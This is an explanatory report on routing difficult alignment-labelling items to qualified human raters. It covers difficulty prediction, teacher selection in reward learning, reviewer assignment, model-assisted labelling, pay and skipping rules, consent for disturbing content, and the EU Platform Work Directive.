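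The researchers then hired five people with advanced medical training to relabel treatments in the 1,000 abstracts that looked hardest and in 1,000 chosen at random. They trained a system on each mixture of expert and ordinary labels and scored it against expert labels on the test abstracts. The score, called F1, combines the share of the right words that the system found with the share of the words it marked that were right.

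| Labels used for training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary raters only | 65.3 |
| Experts on 1,000 random abstracts, ordinary raters on the rest | 68.3 |
| Experts on the 1,000 hardest, ordinary raters on the rest | 70.3 |
| Experts on both sets, ordinary raters on the rest | 70.6 |

Sending experts the hardest abstracts raised the system's score by 5.1 points, compared with 3.1 for sending them random ones. The system scored 68.1 when experts received only the 600 hardest abstracts, so choosing abstracts by difficulty saved about 40% of the expert work.

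Expert labels helped more on hard abstracts than on random ones. Replacing ordinary labels with expert ones raised the score by 8.3 points on the hard set and 6.5 on the random set. The hard abstracts weren't simply better training material, because when the researchers trained on 1,000 abstracts alone, expert labels on the hard set gave a slightly lower score than expert labels on the random set.

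The method needs something better than ordinary labels to learn difficulty from. The medical researchers could use a tagging model because it was fairly good at the same task. A developer who wants to find deceptive proofs or subtle chemical hazards may have no such model, and would need experts to label a sample first. The predictor can also miss hard items that don't resemble the ones it learned from.

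### Choosing whom to ask

An expert on one subject may be a poor judge of another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied this in reward learning, where an AI system learns a goal from people's comparisons. They call the people teachers, and add a reliability term β to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β*a*) / (exp(β*a*) + exp(β*b*))

If A is truly two points better, a teacher with a β of 1 chooses it 88% of the time. With a β of 0.1, that falls to 55%, little better than guessing. A teacher's β varies between comparisons, so a chemist might have a β of 1 on laboratory questions and 0.1 on contract law.

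Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers with different specialities. The AI system learned either to balance a pole on a cart or to make a figure walk. The table gives the average reward the system earned over five runs.

| Who answered each comparison | Pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | 396 | 259 |
| The most expert teacher | 756 | 890 |
| The most expert teacher, with better-chosen comparisons | 794 | 939 |

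Choosing the right teacher more than tripled the reward on the walking task. The result on the pole task is less certain because rewards varied widely between runs.

The third row covers comparisons outside everyone's speciality. The researchers avoided many of these by pairing similar clips, while still favouring pairs on which the learning system was uncertain. An alignment project might avoid some impossible items in the same way, but it can't always, because somebody has to judge the answers when users ask questions that combine medicine and law.

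These gains are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the researchers gave the system each teacher's true β for every comparison, which they acknowledge nobody can observe in real people. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) also assumes that each teacher's error rate is known in advance.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this assumption by estimating β from teachers' past preferences. At each step, the system either acts on what it has learned or pays a teacher for another comparison, and it plans several steps ahead. In simulations of recommending research papers, it did better than methods that asked questions for a fixed period first and methods that didn't choose between teachers.

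A less reliable teacher can be more useful than the most reliable one, even if everyone costs the same. A perfect teacher always picks the better answer, so its choices don't show how much better that answer is. A teacher with a β of 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time when it is two points better and 73% when it is one point better, so the system can estimate the difference from repeated choices. This works only if the system has estimated β correctly.

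Freedman and colleagues' method still doesn't match hard items to experts. It gives each teacher a single β for all items, and it picks the teacher before drawing a comparison at random. It can learn that the chemist is worth paying for in general, but not that the chemist should get the laboratory questions. It also assumes that all teachers share the same values, so it doesn't handle raters who disagree about them.

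### Protecting the worst-served item

A system designed to maximise total quality can neglect hard items even when its skill estimates are accurate. Suppose a chemist and a generalist each have time for one item, and the numbers show how well each rater can judge an item.

| | Chemistry homework | Rare toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0 |

Assigning the homework to the chemist gives the highest total, 1.0, but leaves the toxin item with someone who can't judge it at all. Swapping the items reduces the total to 0.9 but raises the lower score from 0 to 0.4.

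Academic conferences have this problem when they assign papers to reviewers. According to *PeerReview4All* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2018), widely used systems maximise the total match between reviewers and papers, and unusual or interdisciplinary papers are the most likely to get poorly matched reviewers. The PeerReview4All algorithm builds several possible assignments and keeps the one in which the worst-matched paper has the closest match. It fixes that paper's reviewers, then repeats the process for the remaining papers.

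The algorithm doesn't always find the best assignment, but Stelmakh and colleagues prove that it comes within a factor that depends only on the number of reviewers per paper. The guarantee weakens as that number grows, but not as the total number of papers or reviewers does. They also prove that the assignments are close to the best possible for identifying which papers deserve acceptance. Experiments on Mechanical Turk, simulated data and real conference data supported the theory.

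An earlier approach to assigning peer reviewers ensured that every paper had one strong reviewer. Stelmakh and colleagues object that weak reviews can outweigh a good one. Similarly, if an alignment developer pays for one expert label per hard item and then takes a majority vote with two ordinary raters, the ordinary raters could outvote the expert.

PeerReview4All takes the match scores as given. Conferences calculate them from reviewers' papers and stated preferences, but most raters haven't published anything to compare with a prompt. An alignment developer would need test results or work samples instead. The rule also treats every item as equally important, so it might use the chemist's time on an obscure homework question that nobody else can answer. A developer who cares most about safety could apply the rule to safety items first.

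### Dividing the work between people and models

Developers increasingly have a model label the easy items and send people the rest. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes the most common version, in which a model labels everything and people check the labels it is least confident about. It cites savings of 50% to 96% and evidence that raters defer to a model's label if they can see it. The developer should therefore hide the label until the rater has answered.

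Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a more elaborate method for preference data:

1. A language model labels every pair of answers.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels, then uses it to score the same pairs.
3. If the reward model strongly agrees with a label, the label stays. If it strongly disagrees, the system reverses the label automatically.
4. People label pairs from the uncertain region in between.
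5. The developer retrains the reward model on the corrected data and repeats the process.

For example, suppose the language model preferred answer A. If the reward model scores A three points higher, nobody checks the pair. If it scores B three points higher, the system switches the label to B. If the two scores are almost equal, a person may decide.

On Anthropic's public preference dataset and a set of text summaries, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. Models trained on the resulting labels did better than models trained on the fully human-labelled data. However, existing human labels are an imperfect standard, as Wu's check of the Anthropic dataset showed.

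The method is most likely to fail where the language model is consistently wrong. If the language model always prefers the more dangerous of two laboratory answers, the reward model learns the same preference and strongly agrees with its choices, so those pairs look easy. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the apparently easy pairs, but it amounts to less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 160,000 pairs, that is fewer than 160, and if 1% of the pairs concerned laboratory work, the sample would contain one or two of them.

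Comparing several models may catch some of these errors. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had models from six companies label 6,595 remarks by mathematics tutors, using 30 categories such as different teaching moves. Two education experts, who didn't see the models' answers, then each labelled 60 of the remarks the models disagreed on and explained their reasons. Another model used the explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions.

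With the new instructions, the six models' combined labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of 4,032 other remarks, compared with 53.4% with the original instructions and 57.8% with a version the experts had refined over six months. The targeted work took each expert about three hours. Most of the improvement was in the categories that had caused the most disagreement. When experts instead edited changes a model had proposed, accuracy stayed almost the same.

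This is a promising use of scarce experts, because one explanation can improve thousands of labels. But the study covers only one project, which didn't involve alignment data. The two experts had just spent six months on the same categories and had produced the test labels themselves, so a newcomer might not achieve as much in three hours. The study also didn't test explanations of randomly chosen remarks, so some of the gain may come from the explanations themselves rather than from choosing contested cases.

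Agreement between models did not guarantee accuracy either. Even in the ten categories with the least disagreement, the original instructions gave an F1 score of only 0.66 out of 1. Experts who saw only the remarks the models disagreed on would have missed many errors.

### What is left for people

If models label the easy items, the remaining ones are probably harder for people too. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested this on corrections to written English. Four people compared 50 pairs on which three models had all agreed and 50 on which the models had split. Judging from the published percentages, the people reached a consensus on about 31 of the unanimous pairs and 19 of the split ones. This is a small test on grammar, but it suggests that the same items are often hard for both models and people.

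Sending those items to an ordinary rater may therefore gain little. In Tamber and colleagues' small check on privacy leaks, the best model agreed with the researchers' labels almost as well as the majority of raters did (0.59 compared with 0.62). Some developers now send harder items to a stronger model instead. For its more complex tasks, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a large preference dataset using people and models, added models that could search the web.

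People can still improve accuracy on tasks that suit them. *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (2025) reports that several models working together were 91.5% to 99.1% accurate on tasks with a fixed list of answers. On more complex, open-ended tasks, human review raised accuracy to 96%.

Raters' earnings also change when the remaining items are harder. In the earlier example with a flat rate of $0.50 per item, if four in five items are easy, the skilled rater earns $18.75 an hour and the careless one earns about $13.60, so both stay.

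If a model takes all the easy items and the price doesn't change, the skilled rater leaves as before, with only hard items left. The careless rater then gets every item that the system sends to a person because it is hard. Random assignment wouldn't help, because there would be no other rater to assign.

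## How can pay, skipping and consent rules change who takes hard items?

Software can assign hard items only to raters who have stayed. A developer who wants capable raters to stay can change the pay, the consequences of skipping an item, and what raters agree in advance to read. Raters can still refuse hard items, but these changes affect how much they lose by refusing. The experiments on pay and reputation used photographs, typing and ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, so applying their findings to alignment data takes some guesswork.

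### What higher pay attracts

Hassairi's *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages* (2016) used an image-rating experiment on Mechanical Turk to separate the effect of pay on effort from its effect on who takes the work. Each task showed five pictures and paid $0.05 to $0.50, and the researchers drew a new amount for each rater every 24 hours. The lowest pay a rater accepted served as their reservation wage.

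Both effects were small. Raters agreed with the researchers on about 4.5 of the five pictures on average, which left little room for improvement. In Hassairi's preferred model, doubling the pay raised a rater's score by about 0.03 pictures per task, and raters whose lowest accepted pay was twice as high scored about 0.11 pictures higher. The real gains were smaller, because the model assumes that some raters would have scored above five if they could. The effect of lowest accepted pay was about four times the effect of actual pay in this model, and about twice in a simpler one.

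The measure of reservation wages is also crude. A rater who worked on only one day, for $0.40, counts as requiring $0.40, even if they would have accepted $0.05. Only people who worked on several days help separate the two effects. When Hassairi averaged the data so that each rater counted once, higher pay went with worse work. On raters' first tasks, neither effect was statistically clear.

Hassairi suggests that a very generous price may make a client look naive and attract people who hope to get paid for poor work. That is a guess, but it fits the worked pay example, where a higher flat price for hard items benefited the careless rater most.

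*Insurance and Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2025) shows how the size of an hourly offer changed who accepted data-entry work. About 3,000 raters on Prolific spent five minutes copying handwritten sentences. The piece rate was $0.03 per correct sentence, and the hourly offers ranged from $1.20 to $21. The table shows the value of an hour's output. The middle column covers only people whose wage Herbst raised to $21 after they accepted.

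| Hourly wage offered | Took the hourly wage | Kept the piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below $3 | $5.65 | $8.53 |
| $3.60 to $9.60 | $6.93 | $8.81 |
| $10.80 or more | $7.47 | $8.86 |

Only 21% of raters accepted offers below $3, and they were the slowest, while 74% accepted offers of $10.80 or more.

Herbst found a small drop in output under hourly pay, but this may not mean worse work, because the measure counts every completed sentence, including those with mistakes. Raters completed about 22 sentences on average and got about 18 right. If hourly pay made people slower but more careful, the measure would show only the lost speed. A developer who needs raters to read long proofs closely also needs to know whether they became more careful.

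### Prices that follow difficulty

*The Economics of Crowd Organizations*, by Acemoglu, Mostagir and Ozdaglar, proposes that clients who can't tell in advance which items are hard raise the price for an item each time a rater attempts it and fails.

Suppose 80 of 100 items are easy, and the client pays only for successful attempts. Every item starts at $0.50, and unfinished items return in a second round at $1.50. A weak rater, who can do only the easy items, averages $0.40 per attempt in the first round and nothing in the second. A skilled rater, who can do them all, earns $0.50 per attempt in the first round and $1.50 in the second. So the weak rater works in the first round and the skilled rater waits for the second, even though the client hasn't measured the raters' skill or the items' difficulty.

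Acemoglu and colleagues show that this holds more generally. If a rater prefers a later round, so does every more skilled rater, and the right prices lead raters to sort themselves by skill. Two rounds achieve much of what a longer series would.

The prices have to be roughly right. If the second round paid $0.45, the skilled rater would stay in the first, and no one would take the hard items. If it paid $5, the client would waste money. Hard items also take longer to finish, because they reach the second round only after failing the first.

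A bigger obstacle for alignment data is that the client must be able to recognise failure. The scheme suits a computer script that either works or doesn't. But when a weak rater compares two proofs and can't find the mistake, they still choose one, the client pays $0.50, and the item never reaches the second round. The client could instead raise the price when raters disagree, but that would miss items on which they all make the same mistake. It could also raise the price when a rater hands an item back. Raters would then have a reason to hand back items they could have labelled, unless the client stopped them from taking the same item later for more money.

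Setting prices in advance can also work poorly. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked raters on Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs had 1 to 14 faces each. Scores fell as the number of faces rose, where the score measures how closely a rater's boxes overlapped the correct ones, with zero for a missed face.

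| Design | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Two prices: $0.16 for up to seven faces, $0.44 for more | 73.7 |
| A separate price for each photograph, at $0.04 per face | 69.1 |
| A low fixed payment, plus a bonus for each correct face | 59.5 |

When each photograph had its own price, raters took the crowded, well-paid ones first, as a client who prices by difficulty would want, but the scores went down. The higher prices seem to have drawn people to the laborious photographs without making them more careful. Each design used a different group of raters, and only 24 people worked under the two-price design, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap in scores. Doubts about whether the bonus would arrive may also explain the poor result for the third design.

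### Showing raters their mistakes

The same researchers had more success with visible gold items, which, unlike ordinary ones, show raters the correct answer as soon as they submit their own. In this experiment, the screen showed which faces the rater had missed, which boxes matched no face, and how accurate the remaining boxes were.

Giving raters visible gold on about one item in five raised the average score from 73.7 to 75.5. A fuller version that put most of the gold items early, displayed a running accuracy score and paid bonuses for good work reached 79.3. In this version, a rater who failed a gold item immediately got another, and the software could block anyone who failed three in a row. The extra improvement came mainly from the most crowded photographs.

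Some of that gain may have come from a change in which raters remained. The software could block the weakest raters, and Hettiachchi and colleagues also found that many people left visible-gold tasks after a few items. Hata and colleagues saw a similar response when they showed raters their scores. The fuller version changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from raters learning and how much from a better pool of raters. Bonuses alone did no better than warnings.

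Labeling a crowded photograph is also laborious rather than difficult, since anyone who spots the fourteenth face knows where the box goes. Visible gold should therefore work best on alignment items where raters cut corners. Anthropic's early raters, who preferred answers with broken links, might have started clicking on links if they had failed a gold item that tested for this. Gold items like the flawed proof are already expensive to write, and they would also need explanations that raters could learn from. Raters can also use browser tools to flag visible gold items for each other, so the client has to keep replacing those items.

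### Giving trusted raters first pick

Clients can also reward good raters with earlier access to work. In Boomerang, the reputation system built by Gaikwad and colleagues, clients and raters rate each other on a three-point scale. A client's top-rated raters see its new tasks first. When their completion rate falls to, say, 30% of its peak, the software lets in the middle group, and later the bottom one. Each rater's task list starts with tasks from the clients they rated highest. If a client and a rater have never worked together, the software uses the average rating from others.

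The system gives people a reason to be honest in their ratings, because a client who gives a careless rater top marks out of politeness will get more of that rater's work.

To test this, Gaikwad and colleagues had 35 clients rate raters' work and then choose the best of three raters, ten times. Ratings given under Boomerang predicted 4.6 of the ten choices on average, compared with 3.9 for ordinary ratings and 3.3 for guessing. Clients also gave fewer top marks under Boomerang, 8.7 out of 21 instead of 15.2. When 42 raters judged clients in the same way, their ratings predicted 5.6 choices under Boomerang and 4.5 without it.

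The experiments on displaying rejection rates were smaller. Among 12 clients, those who knew raters would see their rejection rates made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. When 40 raters chose from tasks with randomly assigned rejection rates, 75% of the tasks they completed had a rate of 3% or less.

These experiments measured honesty, not the accuracy of labels or who took the hard items. If easy and hard tasks pay the same, giving top-rated raters first pick could make negative sorting worse, because they would take the easy tasks and leave the hard ones. The rule for opening up a task adds to the problem, because if the best raters try a hard task and give up, the pace drops and the software offers the task to weaker raters. A client could avoid this by keeping the task closed and raising its price whenever the pace drops.

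### What happens after a skip

Suppose a project has 1,000 medical items with two possible answers. One rater in ten is qualified and gets 90% of the items right, while the others get 55% right. When the rules allow skipping, half the unqualified raters skip and the qualified ones never do. Under free skipping, the software offers each item to at most three people and leaves it unlabelled if all three skip. Under the last rule in the table, a rater who skips has to give a reason, and "I don't know this subject" sends the item to a qualified rater.

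| Rule | Items labelled | Labels from qualified raters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 1,000 | 10% | 59% |
| Free skipping | 909 | 18% | 61% |
| Skipping with a reason | 1,000 | 55% | 74% |

Free skipping barely improves accuracy here. It also produces fewer correct labels than no skipping (558 compared with 585) because 91 items get no label, though missing labels are easier to notice than wrong ones.

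Asking for a reason works much better, but it leaves the qualified raters, a tenth of the pool, with 550 items to label. If they have time for only 250, the other 300 have to wait. Unqualified raters who don't skip still supply 45% of the labels. Gadiraju's experiment suggests that many of them won't realise they should skip, so a project that can predict difficulty shouldn't wait for raters to report it.

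The skipping rule also affects raters' scores. A ban on skipping keeps scores comparable if the software assigns items at random. Free skipping lets raters raise their scores by avoiding hard items. Sending skipped items to qualified raters lowers those raters' scores unless the client scores easy and hard items separately. If the client penalizes skips, raters will guess instead of skipping.

A ban on skipping also hides raters' reluctance, because those who would have skipped may guess or log off for the day, and a guess looks like any other label. GlobalLogic's rule partly avoided this by asking raters to add a note when they didn't know the subject. When raters can skip freely, the software can record who refused an item, but not whether they found it too hard, too slow or too upsetting. If raters give a reason, the client can send confusing instructions back to whoever wrote them and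 save specialists for the items that need them. The client also gets the record of refusals it needs to check for sorting.

Raters may give whichever reason for skipping causes them the least trouble, so the client should compare the reasons with what it knows about the raters. A chemist who skips every long item and claims not to know enough chemistry is probably avoiding long items.

Pay for skipping is also hard to set. If a skip pays nothing, a conscientious rater who spends two minutes on an item before realizing it is too hard earns nothing for that time, while someone who guesses gets paid. If every skip pays $0.10, a rater who skips ten items a minute makes $60 an hour. The client could pay for a skip only after a minimum reading time and limit the number of paid skips per day.

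### Consent for disturbing material

A skip button offers little protection from disturbing material, because a rater has to read at least some of it before deciding to skip. Raters need to be able to decline before they see any of it. The client can describe the kind of material in advance, put it in a separate task, and offer ordinary work at similar pay to anyone who declines. Without that alternative, people who need the income may not feel free to refuse. Raters also need to be able to stop partway without hurting their record, since they may not know how they will react until they start.

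Extra pay for this work is fair, but it complicates consent. Hassairi's earlier estimates suggest it can take a large raise to offset gruesome images. A premium of that size would attract more people, some of them because they needed the money rather than because the material bothered them less.

Asking for consent also narrows the pool of raters, which could change the labels. Suppose 30 of 100 raters volunteer to read violent text, and 40% of the volunteers would call a borderline answer harmful, compared with 60% of those who declined. A majority vote among the volunteers would label the answer harmless, even though 54% of all 100 raters would call it harmful.

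A client can check for this problem by having everyone rate the same mild items before asking who consents to label severe ones. If the people who later decline rated the mild items as more harmful than the volunteers did, the volunteers' labels on the severe material are probably too lenient. If the two groups gave similar ratings, the client learns less, since they might disagree only about the worst material.

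Labels on disturbing material can also be worse among people who accept the work. In Hassairi's experiment, raters agreed with the researchers on about 1.3 fewer pictures out of five when all the pictures were gruesome than when none were. The gruesome pictures mattered far more than pay. Hassairi describes the two effects as equivalent because their estimates in the preferred model are nearly the same size, but the estimate for pictures is the effect of a one-percentage-point increase in the share that were gruesome, while the estimate for pay is the effect of nearly tripling it.

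Raters who got gruesome pictures wrong may have been careless rather than upset. The correct answer for a gruesome picture was always "unsuitable", so a rater who marked everything as suitable would be right about every ordinary picture and wrong about every gruesome one. Some of the gruesome pictures may also have been fairly mild, since the researchers' search terms included larvae as well as amputations.

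It is harder to estimate how much the work harms raters, because Anthropic's reviewers, who reported low distress, had chosen to do it.

### EU rules on automated work allocation

Software that decides who gets which items, or what each item pays, may now fall under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, operate at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The work can be entirely online, so many labelling platforms probably qualify, though a team whose supervisor hands out items personally might not.

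Coverage depends on where the rater works, not where the company is based, so a rater on an American platform would be covered in Lisbon but not in Nairobi. The rules on automated management apply to freelancers as well as employees, and governments must give people hired through subcontractors the same protection.

A platform must tell raters in writing, by their first working day, which decisions its software makes or supports. It must also disclose the main factors in those decisions, their relative importance, and how a rater's own behaviour affects the result. So a company that used gold-item scores to decide who saw well-paid medical items would have to tell its raters. Raters can ask for an explanation of any such decision. Platforms must also review the effects of their systems at least every two years.

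Several of these rules bear on the remedies for negative sorting:

- **Blocking.** A person has to make any decision to restrict or close an account. Software that blocks raters after three failed gold items might break this rule, depending on whether a block from one task counts as a restriction.
- **Reputation.** Raters have a right to take their ratings and reviews with them to another platform, which could spare experienced raters from starting again as newcomers.
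- **Emotional state.** Automated systems may not process data on a rater's emotional or psychological state. This seems to rule out software that guesses who can tolerate gruesome images. It might even cover a skip button labelled "this upsets me", so a neutral option to decline a category of content would be safer.

The directive also creates a presumption that a rater is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, as defined in national law. A ban on skipping could count as evidence of control, so platforms that want to keep raters self-employed have a reason to let them refuse items. None of these rules requires a platform to send hard items to people who can judge them.

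Most EU governments missed the December 2, 2026 deadline to write the directive into national law. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws, and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating bills. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) put the final number at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is listed with the other three in the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

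The European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). For now, raters in the other 23 countries who want to know why the software keeps sending them toxicology prompts will have to rely on older laws.
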